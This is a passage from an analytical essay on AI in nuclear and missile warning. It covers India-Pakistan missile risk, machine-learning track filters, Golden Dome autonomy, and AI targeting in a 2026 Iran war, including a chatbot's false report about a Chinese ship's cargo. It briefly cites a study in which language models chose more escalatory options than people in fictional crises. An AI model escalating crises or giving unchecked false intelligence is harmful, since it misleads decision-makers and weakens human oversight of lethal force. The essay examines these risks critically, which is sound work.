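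It is less certain that anyone in Pakistan's command spent those seconds wondering about a nuclear warhead. Sanaullah is a politician and was giving an interview, not reporting on an air defence crew's work. His government also had an interest in making India's strikes look reckless, although it had played down the danger during the fighting. On 10 May, after reports that Sharif had called a meeting of the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said no such meeting had taken place.

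India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said on 12 May that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail", meaning that Pakistan's nuclear weapons would not protect it from conventional strikes. India has an interest in making such strikes look safe and Pakistan in making them look dangerous, so neither government's account is good evidence of how great the danger was.

An accident three years earlier gives a better idea of how Pakistan handles a single missile in peacetime. In March 2022 India launched a conventional BrahMos into Pakistan by mistake during what it called routine maintenance and inspection, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile for about seven minutes, from when it was still inside India until it crashed. Pakistan did not fire back. India did not admit the mistake until two days later, so Pakistani officers had to judge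 the missile without an explanation from India.

Pakistan's calm response to the stray Indian missile in 2022 supports the idea that one unexplained missile looks like an accident when nobody expects a war. On 10 May 2025, with the two countries already fighting, nobody could have assumed that a missile was an accident. But there was a new reason for calm, because every earlier missile in the war had turned out to be conventional. An officer at Nur Khan who had followed the previous three days had good grounds to expect another conventional one.

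### Are states that cannot launch on warning safer?

| | United States and Russia | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Time to judge | 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile, less from a nearby submarine | Minutes for a ballistic missile, perhaps 30 to 45 seconds for a low cruise missile |
| Launch detection | Infrared satellites and large radars | Radars, but no known launch-detection satellites of their own |
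| Warheads in peacetime | Many on missiles ready to fire | Thought to be mostly in storage, apart from the missiles |
| Channels of notice | Risk reduction centres and the 1988 agreement | A military hotline and a 2005 agreement that covers ballistic missile tests but not cruise missiles |

Acton argued in 2020 that a mistake about a missile in flight could cause escalation only in a conflict involving the United States or Russia, because no other country could launch on warning at the time. If Pakistan mistakes a conventional BrahMos for a nuclear one, the mistake lasts only until the missile lands and damages an air base without a nuclear explosion, which is obvious without sensors.

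SIPRI notes that the short distance between India and Pakistan can both lower and raise the risk of nuclear use. A government may hesitate to use nuclear weapons on a neighbour because fallout could drift back over the border, but short flight times increase the pressure to retaliate against what looks like a nuclear attack.

A flight of 30 to 45 seconds, though, may be too short to create the danger Sanaullah described. No Pakistani leader could hear the warning, decide and launch a missile in under a minute, especially with the warhead still in storage. Even the United States, after decades of practice, would launch its missiles more than 20 minutes after the enemy fired, on Blair's timeline. A flight of 15 or 20 minutes towards a country that can launch on warning leaves that country enough time to act. The extra minutes also help crews find out whether the missile is real and where it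 is going, but not which kind of warhead it carries.

Short distances can raise the risk before any missile is launched. A government that expects no useful warning may move its warheads to the missiles during a crisis, disperse the launchers or give commanders advance permission to fire. A mistake about a missile in flight could then matter after all. The other side may also see some of these preparations and misread them. Acton's historical cases involve this kind of misreading. In 1962, American analysts thought about 80 Soviet cruise missiles in Cuba were conventional weapons, although the Soviet Union had sent nuclear warheads for them, and American invasion plans were based on that error. During the 1973 Middle East war, a mistaken belief that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt helped trigger an American nuclear alert.

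India and Pakistan are exposed to both kinds of mistake. Pakistan has about 170 nuclear warheads and has tested a dual-capable cruise missile, the Ra'ad. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen and Korda, 2025) found no evidence that the missile had been deployed by July 2025. Acton suspects that Pakistan may want at least one of its conventional missiles to be mistaken for a dual-capable one, because an enemy that is unsure may be more cautious about attacking it.

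So the claim that states without launch on warning are safer holds for a missile already in the air, provided that their warheads really are in storage. It has little bearing on the days before a launch, when the hotline may help more than any radar. Senior Indian and Pakistani officers agreed the ceasefire of 10 May by telephone, so Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) go too far when they write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the two countries have no crisis hotline worthy of the name. But India's two-day silence in 2022 shows that a hotline helps only if it is used.

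### What AI classification could add

Machine learning can help identify the type of missile. A model trained on many launches might distinguish an Oreshnik from an Iskander sooner than a human crew could, by combining small differences in heat, acceleration and path. This would be valuable for identifying launches from a site like Kapustin Yar, and it would rule out a nuclear warhead on any missile that has no nuclear version.

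If a dual-capable missile gives off the same heat and follows the same path with either warhead, sensors are equally likely to record that data in both cases. Bayes' rule then returns the probability the officer started with. If a screen displayed "conventional, 97%", that figure would be a guess about the enemy's intentions presented as a measurement.

Good test results could hide this problem, because every dual-capable missile fired in these wars has carried a conventional warhead. A program trained on those launches could have a perfect record if it labeled every warhead "conventional", but it would then mislabel the first nuclear one. Engineers could tune the program to classify warheads as nuclear more readily, but in a war with hundreds of launches it would then raise false alarms about conventional strikes.

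Software could do better with evidence from before the launch, such as which unit fired and whether guards or special vehicles had been at its base. How well this works depends on the opponent. China appears to keep nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, according to Acton, although their deployment areas may overlap. Russia seems to separate few of its dual-capable missiles, so knowing which unit fired would reveal much less.

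This kind of evidence is also easier to fake than a rocket plume. In the hours after India's strikes on 10 May 2025, an AI-generated recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, according to Nazir and Imtiaz. A program that used such reports to estimate the chance that a missile carried a nuclear warhead could have raised its estimate because of the forgery. Fortunato (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence, Missile Systems, and Missile Defense* that AI can help identify threats in South Asia faster, but can also spread the effects of false data just as quickly.

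## Machine learning in United States missile warning

American missile warning crews already use software that includes some machine learning, according to its developer. The Space Force has also paid for a program to filter out false missile tracks, though it does not appear to have announced that the program entered service. The Pentagon is asking companies for another system that would combine sensor data with intelligence reports. Other companies are writing software to direct the interceptors of Golden Dome, a planned missile defence for the United States. None of these programs is meant to launch nuclear weapons, but some help produce the information on which a president would have to act.

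### From a patch of heat to a confidence score

The software first compares each infrared image with earlier ones and looks for a spot brighter than its background. If the spot appears again in the next images, the software joins these detections into a track, which records where the object has been and how fast it is moving.

A learning program then classifies the track as a missile or something else. Engineers train the program on thousands of old tracks that people have labelled as real or false. During training, it adjusts the weight it gives to each feature, such as speed, shape or altitude, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. It can also use the infrared signature, which is the way the brightness of the exhaust changes as a missile climbs. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how software could compare a suspected launch with the signatures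 of known missiles to check whether a warning is credible.

Sensor fusion adds data from other satellites, radars and intelligence. The output can be a confidence score, such as "missile, 90%". The score should be calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 events scored "missile, 90%" turn out to be missiles.

Much of this is possible without machine learning. A new American radar at Clear, Alaska, distinguishes the lethal objects in a missile attack from the harmless ones. Combat Forces Command, the part of the Space Force that accepted the radar for missile warning, attributes this ability to "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms" and does not mention machine learning.

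### Software already in use

On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron, at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, accepted new software for processing data from the infrared satellites. The software is part of FORGE, a ground system that supports today's SBIRS satellites and will support their successors. SciTec (2025), the company that developed the software, says that it has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that this makes the system more sensitive, letting crews detect stealthier missiles sooner and track them for longer.

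In its official notice, Space Operations Command promises more speed, accuracy and automation but does not mention machine learning. SciTec has an interest in making its product sound advanced, so its phrase is weak evidence of how much the system depends on learned models. Some machine learning is probably in use, though, since Defense One (2025) had reported the month before that target warning already had AI elements.

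### Northrop Grumman's false-track software

The program to remove false tracks began as an entry in a Space Force contest in 2022. Anita McCorvey, who led the team maintaining the existing warning satellites, won $3 million for the idea, and the project's budget grew to $5.4 million. Kane compared the program to a spam filter in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*. The defence company Northrop Grumman wrote the software.

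Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to Sodders (2023) in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. That would mean only about five real events a month, yet the crews at Buckley usually count six to twenty missiles on a single quiet shift. The figures probably measure different things. The 1,200 may include faint tracks that existing software discards before anyone sees them.

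In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the new method removed 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real, and the strength of the result depends on that number. If one track in 1,200 was real, the study included only about 83 real events, and discarding none of them would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a loss rate above about one in 28. If half the tracks were real, the same result would rule out a loss rate above about one in 17,000.

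Accounts also differ on what the operator would see. McCorvey wanted to minimize what operators have to read, so that they only make the final decision. John Stengel of Northrop told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that the software would still show operators tracks that did not seem like real missiles and let them decide. Hiding tracks saves more time than marking them as doubtful, but nobody will notice if the program hides a real launch, while an operator who can see the track has a chance to correct the mistake.

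The Space Force expected to accept the software by March 2025, and Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use would start that year. Neither SciTec nor Space Operations Command mentioned Northrop's program when FORGE entered service. The Space Force may have built the software into FORGE, which can take in software from other projects, put it into service without announcing it, or dropped it.

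### The Synthesis Engine

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a more ambitious system. DIU's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, describes software that would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, attribute events to particular opponents, and keep its models of their weapons up to date. Companies had until 24 September to respond, and DIU does not appear to have announced a winner.

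The engine would have to display results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two. It would normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute but cope with bursts of up to five gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. Each alert would come with a confidence score. DIU wants the alerts to be suitable whether an analyst takes part in each decision, a person only supervises, or the workflow is fully automated.

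The five-second limit applies to the software, not to people. In Blair's timeline, warning crews have about three minutes with the satellite data to give a first assessment. Five seconds of processing would leave them almost all of that time, but in an automated workflow nobody would use it.

DIU does not say whether the engine would contribute to nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the engine as a tool for missile defence, where crews must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors.

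DIU requires some safeguards. The software must show its reasoning and where its data came from, which would help an officer see whether a high score came from two sensors or one. Companies must document their models and training data so that the government can evaluate them. But DIU treats a proven ability to test a model against representative operational cases as an advantage in a bid, not a requirement, though a later contract could require more.

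### Fire control for Golden Dome

Golden Dome is meant to intercept ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles, partly from space. The Pentagon puts its cost at $185 billion. According to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*, a limited first stage is due by 2028 and the full system by 2035. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the project, warned in August 2026 that work could stop in October without new funding (Breaking Defense, *If funding falters, ‘there’s no Golden Dome,’ Guetlein warns*, 2026). In October officers were still organizing its cyber defences.

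Guetlein has called the software that connects the radars, sensors and missile batteries a "glue layer", according to GovCon Wire. A consortium is developing it. The companies involved include Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI, according to *Anduril Palantir developing Golden Dome missile shields software source says*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard and based on one unnamed source. The companies aimed to have the software ready for testing in the summer of 2026.

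AI would matter most in fire control, which means choosing which interceptor to fire at which missile, and when. Defense One reported that officials discussed AI-enabled fire control with companies in August 2025 but gave no details. Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, told the same outlet that people could move from taking part in each decision ("in the loop") to supervising a machine ("on the loop"). Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon official, went further, arguing that the system must make decisions without human input (Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

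Their argument is based on the short time available to intercept a missile. An interceptor in orbit can reach a rising missile only while the missile's engines burn. For an intercontinental missile, that is about three to five minutes, and a satellite needs about one of those minutes to detect the launch. In a large attack, software would have to match hundreds of missiles with interceptors that are each within range only briefly.

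On 14 September 2026, Guetlein offered a compromise in which the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and more automated as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, ask who would decide that the threat has accelerated, and what would happen if an opponent learned what makes the system more automatic. They support Golden Dome and work in the industry that hopes to build it. They also say the government "has not yet bought the decision". This looks too strong given the consortium's work. They may be right that no public award covers the rules for firing, but secrecy makes that hard to check.

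Under Guetlein's plan, people would hand over more decisions to machines as a war intensified, which is when the data would least resemble peacetime data. Patriot batteries showed the danger in 1991, when their computers fired at 20 false targets. Too much caution is also dangerous. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan after arriving at the same time as a returning friendly drone. Nobody fired an interceptor at it.

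A mistaken interceptor launch is much less serious than a mistaken nuclear one, though firing at another country's test missile during a crisis could look like the start of an attack. A working defence could also give a president more reason to wait. Guetlein says the first stage would protect against a "decapitation" attack, one on the national leadership. The Institute for Defense Analyses found the shortage of time most worrying in that case. But such a defence could add to Russian and Chinese fears of an American first strike.

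### How a learned program can go wrong

A program can learn to recognize missiles from the many missile tests and conventional launches, but it can learn what a nuclear attack looks like only from simulations, because nobody has ever fired nuclear missiles at the United States. DIU would count the ability to use such synthetic data in a company's favour. Simulations are useful for testing rare events, but they contain only the attacks their designers thought of. Engineers must also keep them away from live displays, because a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's in 1979.

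Wartime data may be unlike anything in the training set. Stengel said that when countries modify their weapons or build new ones, engineers have to add them to the training scenarios. A program trained before November 2024 could not have been trained on data from a combat launch of an Oreshnik. An enemy may also fire from unexpected places, and jamming or damage may change what the sensors record. SciTec says it can update FORGE continuously, which should shorten the delay before the software is trained on a new missile, but every update also changes a program that testers have already checked.

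War can make a confidence score inaccurate even if the program works as designed. Suppose, with invented figures, that in peacetime the program gives 1,000 events a score of 90% and 900 of them are missiles, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Then war breaks out, and burning fuel depots and exploding bombs make convincing false events ten times as common. If the number of missiles stays the same, the program still gives a score of 90% to 900 missiles and 1,000 false events, so only 47% of the events with that score are missiles. If the number of missiles also rises a hundredfold, the score is still 90%, but about 99% of the events are missiles.

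Mixing intelligence with sensor data also risks counting the intelligence twice. If intelligence suggests that an attack is likely, the engine may give a faint signal a higher score, and an officer who has read the same intelligence may then raise the estimate again. If the intelligence justifies making the odds of an attack ten times as high, counting it twice makes them a hundred times as high. NORAD's Cold War practice of treating strategic intelligence as equal to a sensor at least kept it visible as a separate source. A single fused score could hide the role of intelligence unless the display shows which data contributed to the score.

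An opponent can also try to deceive the software by making a missile resemble something harmless, making something harmless resemble a missile, or planting false reports for the software to collect. People can be deceived too, but a crew's reactions may vary, while every copy of a program will make the same mistake. Combining several kinds of data makes deception harder because the opponent has to make them all agree.

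### When two sensors share one fault

The American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree works best when they fail for different reasons. If a satellite and a radar each err in one case in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both err together in one case in a million, as in the earlier example. Now suppose the data from both pass through the same software, and in one case in 10,000 a fault in it makes both wrong at once. If s is the chance of the shared fault, and a and b are the chances that each sensor errs by itself, then:

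chance that both are wrong = s + (1 − s) × a × b

With these figures, the probability of a joint error is about 101 in a million. A fault that is a tenth as likely as an error in either sensor has made joint errors about a hundred times as common. The table shows the effect that different repairs would have.

| Situation (all figures invented) | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent sensors, no shared fault | 1 in 1,000,000 |
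| Shared fault of 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| Same shared fault, each sensor ten times as reliable | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Original sensors, shared fault ten times as rare | about 1 in 91,000 |
| Original sensors and fault, plus a direct sensor feed that exposes 99% of shared faults | about 1 in 500,000 |

Better sensors would do almost nothing to reduce the joint errors here, because nearly all of them come from the software. Adding a third sensor would not help either if its data passed through the same program. A direct feed that bypasses the program helps far more. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had such a feed in November 1979, which let them recognize within a minute that NORAD's attack warning was false.

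Machine-learning programs can share a fault even when engineers build a separate program for each sensor. If two programs learned from the same simulated attacks, both may misjudge an event that the simulations left out. Such faults occur under particular conditions rather than at random. If one case in every 100 occurs in wartime, and the shared fault appears only then, an average fault rate of 1 in 10,000 cases means a rate of 1 in 100 in wartime and zero in peacetime, when engineers do most of their testing.

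### What the software could improve

Fewer false tracks would give crews more time to examine each remaining one. If 6,500 events a month reach a crew, it has to look at one about every seven minutes. Removing 80% of the false ones would leave one about every half hour. Tired people make mistakes, and a crew that dismisses hundreds of false tracks a day may dismiss a real one out of habit. Stengel also pointed out that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so the filter may be necessary to keep the workload from growing.

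Nuclear false alarms would not necessarily also fall by 80%. Crews dismiss nearly all false tracks at the lowest level, and most of the worst alarms had other causes. Of the four alarms between 1979 and 1995, a filter for satellite tracks might have prevented the Soviet one, when sunlight on clouds looked like missiles. It could not have prevented the two American ones, which arose in NORAD's computers rather than in the sensors. The 1995 alarm came from a real rocket, so a good filter would have kept the track.

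Software that looks for faulty equipment might have done more in those American cases. Agahi describes programs that search sensor readings for unusual patterns, which could reveal that a warning comes from a malfunction. In June 1980, a program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with the sensor data could have flagged the false missile counts before bomber crews started their engines. This comparison would not have required machine learning, but machine learning might recognize subtler faults, such as a sensor slowly losing accuracy. Crews would also know when they could trust a sensor that reports no attack. In the Ukrainian lapses of October 2026, officers promptly notified that the data feed had failed would have known not to take the lack of an alarm as reassurance.

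The largest benefit of machine learning could be explaining alarms faster. In the fault-tree model by Barrett and colleagues, 42% of alarms are still unexplained after three minutes. If software halved the average time it takes to explain an alarm, that share would fall to 18%. The share still unexplained after 15 minutes would fall from about 1.4% to 0.02%. But if leaders respond to faster warnings by expecting faster decisions, crews will have no more time to judge alarms than before.

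### What would have to be measured

Software that makes false alarms rarer can also make the remaining ones more convincing, as Bayes' rule shows, and automation bias may add to the effect. If the software cut the number of false alarms that reach leaders by 80%, the risk of a mistaken launch would fall unless leaders became at least five times as likely to fire on each one. To know which effect is larger, the Space Force would have to count the false alarms that reach senior officers with and without the software. The 80% figure in its study refers to tracks, most of which would never have reached those officers.

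It would also have to test the program on launches that were not in its training data. Engineers could use recordings from Ukraine and Iran if they kept some out of training. Testers could leave out a whole type of missile during training, then see whether the program recognized it. They could use other recordings to test how it coped with jamming and missing sensors. They would need to report how many real missiles it missed and compare its confidence scores with what actually happened, separately for peace and war.

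Shared faults are much harder to measure. About 30,000 independent cases without a joint error would be enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, which would take about five months to collect at 6,500 events a month. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million cases, or 38 years. Replaying old recordings would be quicker, but 100,000 of them without a joint error would rule out only rates above about 1 in 33,000, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the recordings. Testing can therefore reveal a shared fault that occurs often, but it cannot show that joint errors are as rare as they would be with independent sensors. This is a strong reason to keep a direct feed that bypasses the software.

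The software's effect on people needs separate tests. In an exercise, some crews could work with the software and others without it, and the organizers could make some of the scores wrong without telling the crews. They would then measure how often each group recognized a false attack, how often it dismissed a real one and how long it took, to see whether the crews used the extra time to check. Senior officers would have to take part too, since they may see only the score and have no sensor data to compare it with.

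## AI decision support for commanders: the Iran war of 2026 and plans to strike before launch

Commanders also use software to choose targets and plan attacks, and the American military used AI for this on a large scale in its 2026 war against Iran. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but similar tools could help the United States find a nuclear-armed opponent's missiles and attack them on the ground.

### How software can push a leader towards action

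SIPRI distinguishes three functions of decision-support systems. They can describe a situation, for example by marking enemy missile launchers on a map. They can predict what will happen next, such as whether those launchers are about to fire. They can prescribe a response, such as an air strike on the launchers. Some systems do more than one.

The wording of a description can influence a leader even if every fact behind it is correct. A map label reading "preparing to launch" is more alarming than one reading "moved since yesterday", although both could describe the same truck. Users may also overestimate a system that answers in fluent everyday language.

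Predictions based on physics, such as where a missile will land, are reliable, but predictions about intentions are much less reliable because nobody can observe intentions directly. A leader who believes a false prediction of a nuclear attack may decide to strike first.

An AI program's recommendation gives the leader something specific to do. The program may offer no usable explanation for it, and even staff who understand the program may have no time to check it. Both problems encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. SIPRI also cites a study in which language models often chose more escalatory options than people did in fictional crises.

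In the United States, Russia and France a single leader can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision. SIPRI thinks requiring several people to agree could reduce the risk from software errors and human bias. It would help less if they all relied on the same software to understand the situation.

### AI targeting in the war against Iran

For the bombing campaign that began on 28 February 2026, American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Maven also contained Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* (2026), the Pentagon had cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI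 by early March because Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but officers could spend longer than that on each target because many people worked at once and part of the list was much older than the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, keeps a target list that was compiled over decades and that military lawyers can review. Reviewers normally check the targets again in the last day or two before a strike.

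It is therefore unclear how much of the speed came from AI. Albergotti writes that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, but the Washington Post reported that Maven generated and ranked targets for the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI helped his staff process vast amounts of data quickly while people decided what to attack and when, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express.

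### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the day Iran hit the warning radar in Qatar, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the American target database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guards site. Walls had separated it from the compound by about 2017, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field. An analyst noted some of the changes in 2019, but not in the target database, only in a system that wasn't connected to it. According to The Decoder, the target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

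The Pentagon has not released its investigation. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They also pointed to cuts in the staff responsible for protecting civilians, and to the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalize the targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to hold the United States directly responsible, and that Washington denies responsibility.

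None of these accounts shows that AI chose the school by itself. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build the target lists, and Bloomberg's later findings are consistent with that. People left a wrong entry in the database, and others trusted software to catch it. Automation bias usually means believing what a machine displays, but here staff may have felt reassured because the machine showed no warning. The absence of a warning was similarly misleading during the lapses in Ukraine's missile alerts.

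The case also supports using AI more to check targets. Albergotti argues that an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. But these tools can search only the records they are connected to, and the analyst's note from 2019 was in a separate system.

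In a war with a nuclear power, an outdated entry could lead planners to bomb nuclear missiles that they took for conventional ones.

### The report about a Chinese ship

A second mistake during the Iran war involved China, which has nuclear weapons. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

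According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave the chatbot secret intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The analyst then used AI again to turn the chatbot's answer into an intelligence report. This may have made the mistake harder to notice, because a report in the standard format looks much the same whether an experienced analyst or a chatbot reached the conclusion.

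The story rests on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source said the report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since boarding a ship need not lead to fighting and officials caught the error. But the chatbot's description of a cargo was enough to start a military operation against a Chinese ship, even though the chatbot had not recommended any action. American officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying AI output, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Several sources also thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily.

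### Plans to attack missiles before launch

Military planners call action against missiles on the ground "left of launch", because it comes before launch on a timeline that runs from left to right. It includes cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the AI used in Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal and could make such attacks on nuclear missiles more likely. Only part of its argument rests on documents or public statements.

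| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon wants ways to stop missiles before launch | A 2014 memo between the Army and Navy chiefs and a 2019 review of missile defence |
| Such attacks will be a core part of Golden Dome | An interview with General Guetlein |
| Russia and China see this as a threat | A joint statement by the two governments |
| Strategic Command is bringing in AI | Contractors' job listings |
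| AI is increasingly part of left-of-launch systems | The journalist's inference from contracts, listings and company statements |
| AI will make leaders readier to strike nuclear forces first | The journalist's inference from operations in Iran and Venezuela |

Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 2019 that the review had made attacks on missile sites part of missile defence, and that this amounted to a first-strike capability. Guetlein used the phrase "left of launch counterattacks". A counterattack normally follows an attack, so he may have meant destroying the remaining launchers after some had already fired, which would be less drastic than striking first.

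The job listings are weak evidence because they show what companies hope to develop, which may be years away from anything officers use. General Dynamics wanted an engineer to use AI to simplify command and control at Strategic Command, and Lockheed Martin wanted a researcher to work on AI for nuclear deterrence. None of the listings that The New Republic describes mentions attacks on nuclear launchers.

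Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is for now giving AI for nuclear operations a lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This makes the claim about the nuclear arsenal look premature, but it does not settle the question of left-of-launch attacks, which aim to stop missiles before they are launched. A conventional strike on nuclear launchers would mainly need better intelligence and planning, which are among the Pentagon's priorities.

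### From a predicted launch to a strike on nuclear forces

There is no public record of an AI prediction leading to a strike on nuclear forces, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the United States is fighting a conventional war against a country that carries its nuclear missiles on trucks. Software correctly detects that the trucks have left their bases. Another program combines this with intercepted messages and predicts a launch. A third lists possible responses, including a strike with conventional missiles, and sets a deadline because the trucks will soon move again. The conventional strike may look moderate to a president whose other choices are to wait for a nuclear attack or use nuclear weapons first.

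Predicting an attack is the weakest step, because a government at war may well move its missiles just to protect them. In an invented example, missile trucks leave their bases before 95% of nuclear attacks, but also on half of all other days. If the chance of an attack that day was 1 in 1,000, seeing the trucks leave would raise it only to about 1 in 530.

High average accuracy would not solve this problem. Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for AI in strategic decisions, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and about 25,000 of them (78%) were right. That average is weak evidence of how well a system predicts rare events. If a program recognized 78% of preparations for a nuclear attack and gave a false alarm on 22% of other days, and the chance of an attack were again 1 in 1,000 a day, only about one in 280 of its alarms would be real.

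A strike would also probably leave some missiles intact. If the United States found 90% of the launchers and destroyed 90% of those it found, each launcher would have an 81% chance of destruction, and 19 out of 100 would survive on average. If the outcomes are independent:

chance of destroying every launcher = pⁿ

Here p is the chance of destroying any one launcher and n is the number of launchers. With p at 0.81, the chance of destroying all of them is about 12% for ten launchers and less than one in a billion for a hundred. If AI raised both 90% rates to 95%, the chance would be about 36% for ten launchers and 1 in 29,000 for a hundred. This fits SIPRI's view that large, varied arsenals will probably remain fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable.

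How the opponent interprets the strike depends partly on whether the prediction was right. A government that was about to fire would know what the United States was trying to stop. But if a government had moved its trucks only to protect them, it would see part of its nuclear force destroyed for no apparent reason and would probably conclude that the United States was trying to disarm it. It would then have to decide whether to fire its surviving missiles before a second strike, so a mistaken prediction could cause the launch that the strike was supposed to prevent.

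Some of this fear could build up before anyone attacked. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, has warned that continuous AI tracking of a state's nuclear forces could weaken its confidence that it could retaliate. In a crisis, this could give states more reason to strike first. SIPRI (2026) found similar concerns among Chinese experts that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence and intensify escalation. In their joint statement, Russia and China said that Golden Dome encouraged the development of ways to destroy missiles and their supporting infrastructure before launch.

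An early conventional strike could still save a city if the prediction were right and the opponent had only a few missiles, and a cyberattack might even stop the launch without killing anyone. The New Republic writes that left-of-launch methods degraded North Korea's missile tests during the Obama years, but this is hard to verify because new missiles often fail without sabotage. Stopping a test is also much less dangerous than attacking a nuclear force in wartime, because a government that loses a test missile has less reason to fear that it is about to lose its whole arsenal.

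### Would AI rush leaders or give them more time?

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin think AI could contribute to nuclear war without recommending a strike or making a factual error. In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that images, reports and interpretations can now reach leaders faster than leaders can absorb them. In one of their scenarios, AI correctly detects moving missile launchers, and a worried official suspects preparations for an attack.

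They support their argument with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Respondents read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no further American troop deaths. Some were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others 2 million. Support was almost the same, at 31.6% and 27.6%. When respondents later saw both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but 40% now supported one of the two, mostly the smaller. Slovic and Lin attribute the small effect of the death toll to "psychic numbing", the failure of feelings to grow in proportion to the scale of suffering.

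The experiment involved neither AI nor national leaders, so it is only indirect evidence about what a president would do with decision-support software. It does show that the list of options influenced people even when they had accurate casualty figures. Prescriptive software produces such lists. If it listed a limited nuclear strike next to a much larger one, the limited strike might seem more acceptable, even if nobody intended that effect.

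Supporters of AI expect it to give leaders a clearer picture. Agahi points out that without it, analysts may struggle to process satellite, radar and intelligence data fast enough in a crisis. Officials at Rhombus told Politico that their software had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. The company has an interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is plausible. For example, software that had recorded a hundred earlier dispersals of missile trucks could show a president that none of them had led to a launch.

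Earlier detection could also turn minutes of warning into days, though leaders gain from this only if they use the time to check or negotiate. In 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba while crews were still preparing the sites, so President Kennedy had days to consider his response. He chose a blockade and private diplomacy, although his military chiefs wanted to bomb. In the Iran war, AI saved the planners time, but the order for a massive first assault still left them too little time to check their targets. This supports the worry that leaders will use faster analysis to act faster, although one war that the United States chose to begin cannot show what a president would do under threat of nuclear attack.

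### What Strategic Command wants from AI

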